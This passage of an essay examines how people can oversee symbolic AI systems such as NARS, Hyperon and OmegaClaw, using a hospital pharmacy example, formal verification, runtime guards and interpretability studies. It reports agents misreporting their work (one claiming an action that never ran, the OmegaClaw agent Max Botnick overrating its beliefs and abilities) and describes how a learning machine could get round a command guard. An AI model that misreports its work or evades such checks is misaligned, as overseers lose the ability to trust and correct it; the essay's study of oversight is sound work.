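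Even a fixed definition can leave doubt about what it applies to. Paine mentions that McDermott's paper discusses how to represent a barn that burned down and was rebuilt. If the hospital replaces the refrigerator on ward 3, a rule about "the ward 3 refrigerator" could apply to the new one, the old one now in the basement, or both.

People settle many such doubts by talking. In *What Did You Mean by That?*, Rapaport (2002) argues that people can understand each other by negotiating meanings. He is responding to the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore, who argued that no two people can understand each other if a word's meaning depends on its relations to all the others. Like Rapaport, Wang expects communication to help, by bringing a system's terms closer to common usage. A pharmacist could discuss borderline cases with the machine and enter the verdicts as evidence. But the nurses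 and the finance office also communicate with it, and in the example their entries caused the shift. The usage the machine learns depends on everyone who supplies input, and on how much they supply.

### What the author of a goal still has to do

Entering "harm" as an anti-goal takes a few seconds, but people must also establish which events count as harm and keep checking that the machine classifies the same events as harm. An explicit store lets them inspect and change the term's relations, but they still have to work out what those relations should be.

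Some precautions take little work. The hospital could import each source under its own term, such as "harm ticked on incident form", and connect these terms to "harm" only through beliefs that a pharmacist had reviewed. It could also record a hundred concrete cases with agreed verdicts and query the machine about them every month. The first incident form alone would have lowered the frequency of the belief about doubtful insulin from 1.0 to 0.5, so the next monthly check would have shown the change.

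Such a list covers only the cases somebody thought of, and it can go out of date. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong describes "model splintering", in which the concepts used to define a goal break down. One example is the ether, the substance physicists once believed carried light and later dropped from their theories. The pharmacy could face a small version of this if a manufacturer replaced expiry dates with labels that change colour as the insulin warms. The machine's term "expired" might still have all its old relations, but none of them would determine whether a vial with a half-changed label was usable. A pharmacist would have to decide that and add the answer to the store.

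## What people and proof tools can check in a large store

A pharmacist can review a hundred test cases about harm in a morning. With a store of millions of statements, either people have to find the few that matter or a program has to do the checking.

### Goertzel's case for observability

In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1* (2026), Goertzel argued that Hyperon would be easier to observe than a neural network. Goertzel thinks the outcome of self-improving AI depends on seven conditions. One is observability, which means that people can tell what a system is doing and notice when it becomes dangerous, rewrites its own code or gets copied.

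Goertzel calls a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, "pretty much a black box", because people have to infer its goals from its behaviour. In Hyperon, an overseer could read the chain of PLN inferences behind a conclusion, query the AtomSpace, and trace how attention moved between items. The program-evolution component, MOSES, produces candidate programs that people can read. Goertzel also expects Hyperon's abilities to grow in small steps, such as a revised belief or a newly tested program, which people could follow as they happened.

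If a pharmacy machine were built on Hyperon, its inference chain would show how it concluded that eye drops are safe at room temperature, and a query would list all its other beliefs about them. The attention trace might show that the machine hadn't used its belief about refrigerator alarms for a month. This would be valuable because a search of the memory shows only that the belief is there.

The essay reports no test in which people oversaw a Hyperon system. It defines observability by what people can notice, but the features it lists only determine what they can look up. In a large system, people can look up far more than they will notice. If every conclusion rests on two premises and a chain goes back ten levels, it contains 1,023 inferences. A technician could read any of them, but nobody will read them all before each order.

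A reader's comment under the essay describes another kind of check, which compares an AI agent's report with the actual state of the system. In the commenter's set-up, an agent reported in a fluent, well-structured message that it had completed an action that never ran, and a separate layer caught the error by making this comparison. This is one person's anecdote, but the method takes few resources and works even if every component is a black box. In the pharmacy, it would mean counting the vials, which can reveal a wrong number in the memory that reading the memory would not.

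### MYCIN and the reasons behind its rules

Programmers have been building readable stores since the 1970s, so there is some history to compare with Goertzel's argument. MYCIN, a Stanford program, used about 500 if-then rules to diagnose bacterial infections and recommend antibiotics. When it asked for a test result, the doctor could type WHY to see the rule it was trying to apply. Typing HOW showed the rules behind a conclusion. Scott, Clancey and colleagues argue in *Methods for Generating Explanations* that both experts and non-experts are more likely to accept a program that can explain its actions.

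These explanations replayed a record of the program's steps, so they could cover only what was in the record. MYCIN's programmers had at first written the part that chose drugs as ordinary code, because it was hard to express as rules. The program could therefore justify a diagnosis rule by rule, but could not do the same for a particular prescription.

Even a complete record can leave the reader puzzled. Clancey (1993) describes writing an essay in 1975 about a rule that told the MYCIN program not to prescribe tetracycline to children under seven. Clancey knew what all the words meant but couldn't see why the rule was correct. The missing reason is that tetracycline can permanently discolour teeth that are still forming. A doctor who knows this, unlike someone who has read only the rule, can judge when to break the rule, for instance if a child's life is in danger and no other drug will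 work.

Clancey, in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, found that this was a general problem. The rules played different roles and had different kinds of justification, and the people who wrote them had chosen and ordered the conditions for reasons the rules did not record. Clancey noticed the gap while building GUIDON, a program for teaching students using MYCIN's knowledge. He calls it "completely surprising" how little MYCIN's explanation facility could do for a student.

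NARS and Hyperon could store such reasons as further statements, but somebody would have to enter them or the system would have to learn them. If the pharmacy machine had learned from a series of complaints not to send tetracycline to the children's ward, a technician who read the stamp on that belief would find the complaints but nothing about the drug's effect on children's teeth. The technician could then explain how the machine formed the belief but couldn't tell whether it was right.

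### XCON and Cyc

XCON, which the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used to configure its computers, became harder to change as its rule base grew to keep up with a changing world. In 1980, under its earlier name R1, it had 772 rules. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway et al., 1987) reports that it had grown to 6,200 rules and that about half of them changed every year. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but DEC was writing a successor in a new rule language to make maintenance easier.

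At that rate, the maintainers had to handle about 12 changed rules every working day. Each rule applies in a particular situation and changes it, which may trigger other rules or stop them from applying. Among 6,200 rules, there are about 19 million pairs that could interact. The maintainers could read every rule, but they couldn't tell from reading them what a change to one would do. XCON was also an easier case than NARS because people made the changes, while a NARS changes its own beliefs with every input.

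Cyc, a much larger store of common-sense knowledge, contains tens of millions of assertions. Douglas Lenat started it in 1984, and its staff wrote much of it by hand. Its developers divided it into "microtheories", contexts that should each be free of contradictions but may contradict one another. For example, Dracula can be a vampire in one microtheory while vampires don't exist in another.

Dividing the store into contexts makes checking for contradictions manageable, since a new assertion has to agree only with its own context and those it inherits from. But an overseer must also check that the system uses the right context for each question. Reading every assertion is impractical. At ten seconds each, one person working full time would need about 14 years to read ten million assertions, and that doesn't include time to compare them with each other.

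### Whether people notice a clear model's mistakes

An overseer rarely reads a whole store, and more often has to decide whether to accept a single recommendation. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether seeing a model's workings helps people make this decision. Across four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple formula that added up an apartment's features.

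Everyone in an experiment saw the same apartments and essentially the same predictions. The researchers varied only how they presented the model. It used either two features or eight, and participants saw either how much each feature added to the price or a black box. The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a fifth group with no model. Participants with a model guessed what it would predict for each apartment, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

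The last two apartments were trick cases. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced a one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment far too high.

People who saw the clear two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. But on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box followed theirs, even though following it more closely would have made their estimates more accurate. On the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see the model's workings corrected its inflated price less than those who couldn't. The other trap, an apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, had a real sale price. The clear-model groups' estimates were further from that price than the black-box groups', and people without any model came closest.

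| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Correction of the model's big mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Worse with a clear model |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to typical US levels | Worse with a clear model |
| 3 | 1,000 | Participants first priced every apartment without the model | No significant difference |
| 4, no warning | 397 | Two-feature models only | Worse with a clear model |
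| 4, with warning | 403 | A message pointed out the unusual apartments | No significant difference |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. In the fourth experiment, a short warning removed the disadvantage, which fits this explanation. They suggest hiding a model's workings until the user asks for them, warning users about unusual cases, and having users make their own estimate first.

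The participants were members of the public recruited online for a few dollars, and the model was a short formula. A pharmacist working on a familiar subject might do better, though an AtomSpace would contain far more to distract them. The experiments also offer some support for transparency, because the researchers found the model's weakness by reading its formula and used it to design the traps. Reading the formula helped people who were looking for faults and had time to think, but not people who had to get through a dozen apartments. A hospital could therefore warn staff when an order looks unusual and leave the store itself to an auditor.

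### Questions an overseer can put to the system

A system that hides its workings until someone asks must be able to answer questions about them. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) proposes such a design for robots in places like nuclear waste stores. A BDI agent makes the high-level decisions, and an "Explainer" receives the same information and records which event triggered which plan. Neural networks do only narrower jobs, such as recognising objects in images.

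An operator could ask why the robot went to waypoint C instead of waypoint B, and the Explainer would look up the obstacle that changed the plan. An inspector could ask why the robot can't go to waypoint X. The Explainer would have the agent try the instruction in a dry run, without moving, and would report what prevented it, such as X being too close to a drum of waste. The second kind of question is more useful for preventing harm. If a pharmacist asked the stockroom machine why it couldn't cancel a ward's order, and the dry run found nothing to stop it, the hospital would learn that the safeguard was missing before the ward ran out of medicine.

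Luckcuck and colleagues had not yet built the system. They note that some existing tools for explaining BDI agents rely on debugging features, so the explanations may suit only programmers. There is little evidence about what other people find helpful. They cite two studies, with 30 and 38 participants, in which people often preferred explanations that named the goal of an action. In one of the studies, people may have preferred those explanations because they were longer and more detailed.

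### How a model checker explores an agent

A dry run tests one instruction against the agent's present beliefs. Formal verification covers every situation on a stated list. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, apply it to BDI agents with a model checker, a program that explores all the ways another program can run. The user supplies three things:

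- the agent's actual program, including its initial beliefs, its goals and its plans
- a list of everything that its sensors and other agents could tell it
- a property to prove, written in a formal logic

The checker runs the agent on a virtual machine that can save a state and return to it. After each action, the agent receives a random selection from the list of inputs. The checker tries one selection, then returns to the saved state and tries each of the others. If the delivery robot can perceive only whether it has dropped a parcel and whether the lift is broken, there are four combinations after each action and 1,024 sequences after five. Many sequences lead to the same state, which the checker needs to explore only once.

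One of the properties that Dennis and colleagues proved concerns an agent that controls a car's speed:

□(A accelerate → B safe)

The square means "at every moment", A marks the agent's latest action, and B marks a belief. Whenever the agent accelerates, it believes the car is a safe distance from the one in front. The checker verified this for every combination of the listed inputs, including an odd one in which the driver brakes and accelerates at the same time.

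The researchers also checked an agent that moves a satellite into formation and switches to a spare fuel line if a thruster fails. The following results come from a laptop with a dual-core processor:

| Property proved | Thrusters that may fail | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If planning and movement succeed, the agent eventually believes it is holding its position | None | 33 | 10 seconds |
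| The same, if the fault is also repairable and switching fuel lines works | One | 2,890 | 7 minutes 19 seconds |
| If planning succeeds, the agent eventually believes either that it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken | Three | 16,609 | 1 hour 18 minutes 42 seconds |

The satellite agent had been through simulations and trials on physical hardware, but the checker still found gaps in its plans. For example, the agent had no suitable response if it abandoned a manoeuvre and then learned that another thruster had broken. The researchers added plans for such cases. The method found real faults that testing had missed, which is better evidence for explicit plans than any general argument about readability.

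### What such a proof assumes

The property about the car concerns only what the agent believes, so if a sensor is wrong, the agent can satisfy the property and still hit the car in front. Dennis and colleagues limited the property to beliefs because they think nobody can fully verify an autonomous system together with its surroundings. They prove what the agent will decide and state their assumptions about the world separately.

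Another of their examples is a robot searching nine squares for a person buried under rubble. To prove that the robot would actually find the person, they had to assume that its sensors and motors worked and that the person stayed still. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (2025) likewise lists assumptions for a nuclear inspection robot with a verified agent. The robot must receive a detailed map of the inspection points, its charger must stand outside the room, and radiation must remain stable. An overseer can check such a list more easily than the same assumptions buried in a model's code.

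Size also severely limits checking. Dennis and colleagues, who call their tool very slow, could not include failures of all three thrusters in the second satellite property because the check would have taken too long. Computers are faster now, but each added yes-or-no input doubles the number of combinations after every action, so a machine a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more such inputs at a single step.

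In AgentSpeak, a widely used BDI language, programmers also have to write the plans by hand before anyone can check them. *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* (2025) proposes generating them automatically from goals written as logical formulas, which would save work and take account of what other agents might do.

### Proof and openness

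A NARS would be far harder to check in this way. If each input adds one positive or one negative unit of evidence to a belief, a belief with at most 100 units can be in any of 5,151 states. Two such beliefs can be in about 26.5 million combinations of states, not counting goals or priorities. To simplify, a checker could record only whether each belief is strong enough to trigger an action, but that record wouldn't show how many more inputs would change the result.

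The list of inputs is a deeper problem. Dennis and colleagues could write one because the satellite had a fixed set of sensors and messages. Under AIKR no such list is possible, because the system is open and people can give it terms that nobody has used before. If a delivery note introduced a new drug, the hospital could not be certain that what was proved about the pharmacy machine's memory on Monday would still be true on Tuesday.

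In the dialogue with Muehlhauser, Wang accepts that fixing a system's goals, knowledge and resources might guarantee its safety, but objects that such a system would not be intelligent. Wang makes the same objection to a system that derives only provably consistent goals. Wang adds that logic and probability theory can prove only their own theorems. Whether a machine will behave safely in the world is an empirical question, on which there can be strong evidence but no proof.

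Dennis and colleagues largely agree with Wang about the world outside the agent, so they restrict their proofs to the agent's decisions. Wang's argument against a guarantee for the whole machine is convincing, but it is no reason to give up a proof about part of it.

One way to get such a proof is to keep checking as the system learns. Dennis and colleagues suggest, as future work, that an agent could test each new plan against its safety constraints before adopting it. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) goes further by proposing agents that verify their own models of the world while learning them and track how much confidence each guarantee deserves. It builds on methods that ensure a new way of choosing actions performs no worse than an old one. This research programme has not yet produced a working system. Under AIKR, the checks would also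 compete with everything else for processing time, and a machine that has to respond to a delivery at the door may not have an hour and 18 minutes to run them.

### Verifying a small part that doesn't learn

The alternative is to leave the learning system unverified and put a small, fixed program between it and the world. *Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) applies this approach to a four-wheeled inspection robot. Ordinary navigation software drives the robot, while a BDI agent with a single plan monitors the distance sensor and signals a stop if something comes within 5 centimetres. Another small program, the interceptor, then replaces every wheel command with a speed of zero.

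The researchers used a model checker to prove that whenever the agent believes it is too close to an obstacle, it eventually believes it has stopped. They also proved that a simplified version of the interceptor blocks all movement while a stop is in force and otherwise passes commands on unchanged. In simulation, the agent had to step in several times, even after the researchers adjusted the navigation software to avoid risky paths. In the laboratory, they moved obstacles into the robot's way, and it stopped every time.

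The proof about the agent is weaker than the safety requirement, which was to stop immediately. The checker can't express exact times, so the researchers proved only that the agent eventually carries out its plan to stop. The plan's last step adds the belief that the robot has stopped, whether or not it has, so tests have to show that the wheels actually stop. Benjumea and colleagues point out that stopping can itself be unsafe, for instance next to a hazard. In this prototype, the safety agent also shared its sensor and computer with the software it supervised, which a final version should avoid.

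Their navigation software did not learn from experience as a NARS does. But the proof about the interceptor doesn't depend on where the commands come from, so it should also hold for a learning system, as long as that system can't alter the interceptor or its input signals.

The hospital could put a similar guard between the pharmacy machine and its suppliers. The guard would block any cancellation of a ward's order unless a pharmacist had entered a valid code. It would check only whether the message is a cancellation, whether the order belongs to a ward, and whether the code is valid, so a person could check all eight combinations by hand. The machine could still learn anything and adopt any goal, so the guard would preserve the openness that Wang considers essential.

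The guard would recognise a cancellation by the command the machine sends, so it wouldn't matter what the machine had come to mean by "harm". But the machine could achieve the same result through commands the guard allows, such as ordering so much vaccine that the ward's insulin no longer fits in the refrigerator. The hospital could add a rule about space, and more rules as it found other problems, but each would make the guard harder to verify. Blocking a command can also do harm. If a manufacturer recalled a drug at night, when no pharmacist was there to enter the code, the guard would stop the machine from cancelling the ward's order for it.

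## What the systems can do, alone and joined to a language model

How closely people need to watch an AI system depends on what it can do. Stand-alone NARS systems have learned simple games, labelled the contents of shop shelves and warned drivers in a simulator. They play the games about as well as basic reinforcement learning systems do.

### Small games and control tasks

Hammer compared OpenNARS for Applications (ONA) with a Q-learner that kept its estimates in a table. Each program attempted each task ten times, with 10,000 steps per attempt. In Space Invaders, the only input was whether the enemy was to the left, right or straight ahead, and the program could move left, move right, shoot or do nothing. In the last task, a simulated robot collected food in a grid with walls.

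| Task | Measure | ONA | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders | Share of shots that hit | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Pong | Share of balls hit | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Pong without the stop action | Share of balls hit | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Grid robot | Food items collected | 91 | 87 |

The clearest difference is in Pong, where choosing "left" keeps the bat moving until another action changes that. What happens next therefore depends on earlier actions, but the Q-learner took only the current input into account. It never learned to use the stop action, while ONA learned it in seven runs out of ten. ONA has the better scores for the grid robot, although Hammer writes that Q-learning was slightly ahead by the end.

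Hammer also drew a graph of ONA's beliefs after a game of Pong. It showed mixed evidence that moving left when the ball is to the left leads straight to a hit, and strong evidence for a two-step route in which the bat moves left until it is level with the ball and then stops. This is an example of reading a NARS to find out why it acts as it does. But the Q-learner was readable too, because with three inputs and four actions its table needed only about a dozen numbers. Those numbers give the value of each action, but not what the action leads to.

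*NARS vs. Reinforcement learning* (Beikmohammadi, 2022) compared ONA with Q-learning on seven harder tasks, with a single run of 100,000 steps for each program. Q-learning did better in Flappy Bird, a taxi game and a cliff-walking game. ONA did better at crossing a frozen lake with holes in it, even when the ice was slippery and a move went in the intended direction only a third of the time.

The set-up partly explains this. The Q-learner lost 100 points whenever it stepped off the cliff, while ONA received an event only when it finished the task, so it had no anti-goal to steer it away from the edge. On the ice, the Q-learner's settings put it at a disadvantage. Its learning rate of 0.7 meant each new outcome replaced 70% of the old estimate, which makes estimates erratic when the same action has random results. It also cut its random exploration to about 6% after 300 attempts, whether or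 not it had ever reached the goal. Beikmohammadi accepts that other settings might change the result. *Comparing NARS and Reinforcement Learning* (Beikmohammadi and Magnússon, 2023) again found ONA competitive, particularly when outcomes are partly random.

ONA may also be good at returning to something it learned earlier. In *Comparison of Machine Learners on an ABA Experiment Format* (2021), Eberding, Thórisson and colleagues had five programs learn to balance a pole on a moving cart, then swapped the "left" and "right" commands, and later swapped them back. All five did much worse after the first swap. According to the paper's summary, only ONA got back to its original level after the second, which the researchers take as a sign that it had kept its earlier knowledge.

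The detailed results are less clear-cut, because two of the other programs reached the success threshold faster after every swap, according to the paper's discussion. ONA also had an extra action, not pushing the cart, and ran only five times, while most of the others ran 30 times. If the finding holds, it matters for oversight as well as performance. A machine that keeps old knowledge adapts quickly when conditions change back, but a habit that staff trained out of it might also be easy to revive.

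These programs can learn from very little data. *DriftScript* demonstrates this with an engine based on ONA that twice observed the sequence "see food, grab, have food". When the engine next saw food and had the goal of having food, it grabbed.

### Shop shelves and traffic

*A Metamodel and Framework for Artificial General Intelligence From Theory to Practice* reports that a large amount of partly contradictory input made OpenNARS perform poorly. The system had to classify the rectangles in a camera image as shelves, products or neither. One scene contained 152 rectangles, 107 of them products, and took 1,478 Narsese statements to describe. OpenNARS's accuracy averaged 46.3%, whereas labeling every rectangle in that scene a product would have been about 70% accurate.

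The researchers then had another program pick out one region at a time, starting from the largest rectangle, and give NARS only the statements about that region. Accuracy rose to 94.7%. This large improvement came from managing NARS's attention from outside. Under AIKR, a system should manage its own limited resources, and NARS failed to do so here, even with fewer statements than a hospital pharmacy would probably need.

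Yun, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Neurosymbolic hybrid approach to driver collision warning*, used NARS for a narrower task. Neural networks detected and tracked vehicles in a driving simulator, and NARS decided when to warn an emergency vehicle's driver of a collision. In one scenario, the emergency vehicle was parked beside a motorway and a weaving car approached from behind. The alert came 2.7 seconds before the crash. The researchers also report that retraining raised a neural network's object-recognition score from 0.31 to 0.65, but that score does not measure NARS's performance. They give no rate of false or missed warnings, and they left tests with real drivers for later.

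Their example NARS rule links sounding the alert when a car approaches to not crashing, which is the system's goal. This looks like the notation for avoidance that Xu later criticised. In a warning system, the likely harm is a few unnecessary alerts, but the same notation could do more harm in a system that steered the car.

### Testing Hyperon

Hyperon's developers do not yet have a standard set of tests for it. In *Seeding RSI Toward ASI*, Goertzel describes noticing this at a team meeting after AGI-26, a 2026 conference on artificial general intelligence. The team needs tests because it wants to add mechanisms to a system one at a time, compare each new version with the old one under the same conditions, and keep a mechanism only if it helps.

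The plan includes a maze, a robot garden, a simulated laboratory and several other environments. The developers would calibrate each test with programs built only for that task and with deliberately bad agents, such as one that sends ten times as many messages to produce the same result. In one environment, a fixed program decides what the system may do, and the parts that learn cannot grant themselves new permissions. Goertzel says a single impressive demonstration would not count as evidence of progress. This standard is sensible, and the developers' published stories about their agents do not yet meet it.

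### The distance from the leading language models

The leading language models of late 2026 discuss almost any subject, write and repair large programs, and prove mathematical theorems that people had failed to prove. No stand-alone NARS or Hyperon system is known to do any of these things. Hyperon's developers rely on language models for such work. In *Wild Times in the AGI Lab*, Goertzel recounts producing a 30-page mathematical paper within an hour or two, with GPT-5.5-Pro doing most of the work and Claude and Gemini helping.

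The safety claims for these designs are therefore untested in the systems where they would matter most. No existing NARS could plan around its overseers, so nobody has examined the goals of one that could. ONA's good behaviour in Pong doesn't show how such a system would behave, because in that game ONA can only move a bat and has no opportunity to deceive anyone.

The gap also makes it misleading to compare a readable NARS with an unreadable language model. Hammer could draw ONA's beliefs on one page partly because Pong requires so few. To separate the effects of design and size, someone would have to build a readable system and a neural network that did the same difficult job about equally well, then test which one people could oversee better. A readable system might stop being readable well before it reached that level.

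### Translating English into Narsese

A stand-alone NARS can use only what somebody has written in Narsese, and few people can write Narsese. According to *DriftScript*, fewer than half the characters in 15 sample Narsese programs were letters, and the programs used 20 different symbols. A language model could translate from ordinary English, much as the Soar researchers have language models propose goals for their robot. It could also supply the general knowledge a new NARS lacks.

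*From Natural Language to Executable Narsese* provides 1,000 problems for training and testing such translators. Each problem has premises in English and a claim to judge as true, false or uncertain. For example, the premises might describe someone who values creativity and loves drawings, and the claim might be that this person is not innovative. Nothing in the premises concerns innovation, so the right answer is "uncertain". The 400 easy problems take one or two steps of reasoning, another 300 take three to five, and the remaining 300 take six to nine.

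Every problem also comes in formal logic and in a Narsese version that a fixed program translates from the logic. ONA reasons about the Narsese version for 20 cycles before it receives the question. The result counts as "true" if the frequency of ONA's answer is at least 0.5, "false" if it is at most 0.05, and "uncertain" if it is in between or ONA gives no answer.

The paper reports no accuracy figure for any language model. The researchers trained Phi-2, a small model with 2.7 billion parameters, to choose among the three labels, and describe its behaviour only as encouraging. Phi-2 doesn't write any Narsese, so the experiment doesn't show that a language model can do the translation. ONA scores 100% on the set because the researchers kept only the problems on which its answer matched the right label. They don't report how many they discarded.

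Some of the translations also change the meaning. The rule that a damaged vial is returned or destroyed becomes two rules in Narsese, one concluding that the vial is returned and the other that it is destroyed. When the program cannot turn the whole of a multi-part claim into a question, it forms a question from only the first simple part. The cut-offs are also asymmetric. After the strongest denial in the eye-drops example, the belief that eye drops are shelf stock had a frequency of 0.09, which this scheme would report as "uncertain".

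The researchers acknowledge that they changed the meaning of some rules to fit Narsese and that different cut-offs could change the answers. The changed rules are the more serious problem for an overseer, because the system can reason correctly from them at every step and still reach a conclusion that the original wording doesn't support.

### How OmegaClaw works

OmegaClaw (2026) joins a language model to parts of Hyperon. Patrick Hammer, who developed ONA, wrote the first version after Goertzel suggested improving on OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model act continuously on a computer. OmegaClaw was earlier called MeTTaClaw and HyperClaw, according to Goertzel's *DeAI After Mythos*.

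A short program in MeTTa, of about 200 lines, runs the system. According to Fetch.ai's guide *Build Agentverse agents and connect them to OmegaClaw*, it works roughly as follows under the standard settings:

1. The program wakes up when a message arrives, or after ten minutes without activity. A message from a person allows it up to 50 turns before it goes idle.
2. It assembles a prompt from its recent history, the results of the skills it last used, and a list of the skills available. These include searching the web, running commands on the computer, saving and recalling memories, and formal reasoning.
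3. The language model reads the prompt and chooses what to do next, such as sending a reply or using a skill.
4. MeTTa code carries out the choice. For formal reasoning, it passes the premises to an engine for Non-Axiomatic Logic (NAL), the logic of NARS, or for PLN.
5. The result goes into the next prompt, and the cycle repeats.

The memory has three tiers: a working memory, a long-term memory and the AtomSpace. Long-term recall relies on embeddings, which are lists of numbers a neural network produces to represent a text's meaning. A search returns at most 20 items, so this network influences which memories the language model receives.

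ASI Alliance's *OmegaClaw-Core*, the project's description of its code, promises "auditable proof trails". The agent uses Claude as its language model unless the user chooses another. The document also warns that the agent may delete files and change "its own skills, memory, and operational logic" while it runs, and that hostile text in what it reads could manipulate it. It strongly advises users to isolate the agent and give it as few permissions as possible.

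Goertzel describes the symbolic part as thin but real, and says it still lacks sophisticated control over inference. The language model currently does much of the work that the control mechanism does in NARS.

### Max Botnick's beliefs about itself

The best-known story about OmegaClaw concerns its first agent, which its developers named Max Botnick. Goertzel, one of those developers, tells the story partly in the agent's own words, and it is an anecdote rather than an experiment.

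Hammer asked the agent to audit its beliefs about itself. The agent recorded seven beliefs, and its own check found nothing wrong. A colleague named Kevin then challenged them, and some turned out to be exaggerated. The agent attributed the oversight to keeping the beliefs in separate contexts, none of which held enough information to expose the exaggeration.

The account's figures are hard to reconcile. In one passage, five of the seven beliefs were inflated and came to light only because of Kevin's challenge. Later, the agent writes that its own audit caught none and that Kevin caught two of seven, a detection rate of 0.286. That rate would be correct only if all seven beliefs were inflated, since catching two of five would give 0.4. Goertzel repeats both figures without comment, and the essay does not list the seven beliefs.

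In the same conversation, Goertzel sent the agent a link to a file on Google Drive. The agent replied that it could not open such links but could read uploaded files. It then failed to read an uploaded file, and after Goertzel questioned the original claim, it opened the link. Again, the agent was wrong about its own abilities, and an outsider's challenge led to the correction.

The file was a paper on honesty, which language models had largely written under Goertzel's direction. The agent objected that the paper assumed a system could detect its own dishonesty, and Goertzel had the models add a theorem about compulsory audits:

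H ≤ (ε + K + 2λζ) / (λθ − B)

Here H measures the system's total dishonesty, θ is the share of hidden defects that audits expose, λ is the penalty for dishonesty, ζ is the audit error, K is the relative cost of audits, B reflects the cost of honest repair, and ε is a further error term. The bound applies only when λθ is greater than B. If audits expose nothing, θ is 0 and no penalty is large enough. When θ is 2/7, λ must be more than 3.5 times B. Even an unlimited penalty leaves the bound at 2ζ/θ, which is 0.35 when θ is 2/7 and ζ is 0.05.

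This formalises the reasonable point that punishing dishonesty is useless if nobody can detect it. But seven beliefs are far too few to estimate θ. Even if they were a random sample, two out of seven would be compatible with a true rate between about 4% and 71%.

Goertzel writes in his subtitle that the agent "reprogrammed itself accordingly". When he asked a few days later, the agent replied that it had built and validated several pieces of code for auditing its beliefs across contexts, but that they were not running in its main loop. It called the scheduled audits "validated but dormant". Goertzel mentions no independent check of the code, and the agent that said it worked had just been caught overrating itself.

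Goertzel sees the exchange as a sign that the agent can connect abstract ethical ideas to its own workings. The agent did match terms in the paper to parts it said it had. But a language model can produce such a match from the paper and a description of the agent's program, whether or not the parts work as claimed. Someone could settle this by inspecting the code and planting known contradictions for the agent to find.

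### What the language model decides

If the pharmacy machine ran on OmegaClaw, it might receive a delivery note that reads "new formula: keep eye drops chilled once opened". The language model would have to determine whether to store this and how to word it. It might write "eye drops need refrigeration", which loses the condition about opening the bottle. It would also have to supply a truth-value. Entering the statement at a confidence of 0.99 instead of 0.9 would give this one note as much weight as eleven notes entered at 0.9.

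Small differences in wording can prevent the logic from combining evidence or detecting contradictions. If the model wrote "eye drops are shelf stock" in March and "ophthalmic solutions go on open shelves" in April, the logic would not pool the evidence for the two unless something connected their terms. A pharmacist could deny the March version without reducing the system's confidence in the April version. Something similar may have happened to Max Botnick, since the logic could not detect a contradiction between differently worded beliefs.

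The model also chooses which beliefs the logic reasons from. Ten relevant beliefs form 45 pairs, and if the model passed only one pair to the logic, the conclusion could depend on which pair it chose. The proof would be valid, and an auditor could check every number in it, but it would not show that a belief the model left out supported the opposite conclusion.

Finally, reasoning is one skill among many, so the model can act without using it or can ignore the answer. Goertzel's plans for testing Hyperon include replacing one component with a perfect version to locate a weakness. An overseer could adapt this test to find out how much the answer matters, by reversing the logic's conclusion in a sandbox and checking whether the agent acts differently. If the agent cancels the same orders either way, the proof trail does not explain its behaviour.

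Correcting the store also has limits, because the language model has its own knowledge. A technician might delete the belief that eye drops are shelf stock, and the model could write it again because most of the eye drops described in its training data were kept at room temperature. Goertzel thinks OmegaClaw agents can possess goals, in the sense that they can rebuild a goal after it is damaged. The language model gives them another way to restore a deleted goal.

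### What an auditor can still use

The store does give an auditor something to check. A pharmacist who compared the entry "eye drops need refrigeration" with the original delivery note would notice the missing condition in seconds. This works only if the hospital also keeps the original notes, because an auditor cannot tell from the store alone what the model left out. Similarly, Kevin could challenge Max Botnick's seven beliefs one by one because the agent had recorded them as separate claims.

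The system's logs show which skills the agent used. If the agent cancelled a ward's order, an auditor could find the command, the result before it and any reasoning the model had requested. A programmer could read the main loop in an afternoon, though the skills it calls contain much more code. Since the agent can change its own memory and program, the hospital would have to keep copies of both, along with the logs, where the agent cannot reach them.

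Goertzel plans to move more of the agent's working state out of the language model's prompt and into stored records of its goals, hypotheses, plans and evidence. Auditors would then have more to read and could compare the agent's plans with what it later did. The language model would presumably still write many of these records, so auditors would need to check them against other evidence. For an agent that buys groceries, that evidence would include orders, deliveries and the contents of the refrigerator.

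## How the same oversight tasks go in neural networks

In OmegaClaw, a language model decides what goes into the store and which beliefs the logic uses, so overseeing the whole system includes overseeing a neural network. If the hospital dropped the store and ran its pharmacy on a language model alone, a technician could no longer search for every item that mentions insulin. But researchers have developed ways to read, correct and audit what a language model has learned, and they have measured how well many of these work. Hardly anyone has made such measurements for NARS or Hyperon.

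### Reading a belief

While a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple formula, fitted to these numbers, that estimates something about the model, such as whether it treats a statement as true. The essay *what happens when you train models on false facts* uses one of the simplest kinds. The researcher gives the model many true and many false statements, averages the activations for each group, and takes the difference:

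w = μT − μF

For a new statement with activations a, the probe's estimate is σ(w·a), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. In Llama-3 8B, a small open model, the best such probe averaged 93.5% accuracy on kinds of statements that were not used to build it.

A technician could use a probe to check whether the pharmacy's model treats "insulin belongs in the refrigerator" as true. Unlike a NARS truth-value and stamp, the probe would not show what evidence the belief rests on. It also could not list what else the model believes about insulin, so the technician would have to think of each statement before testing it.

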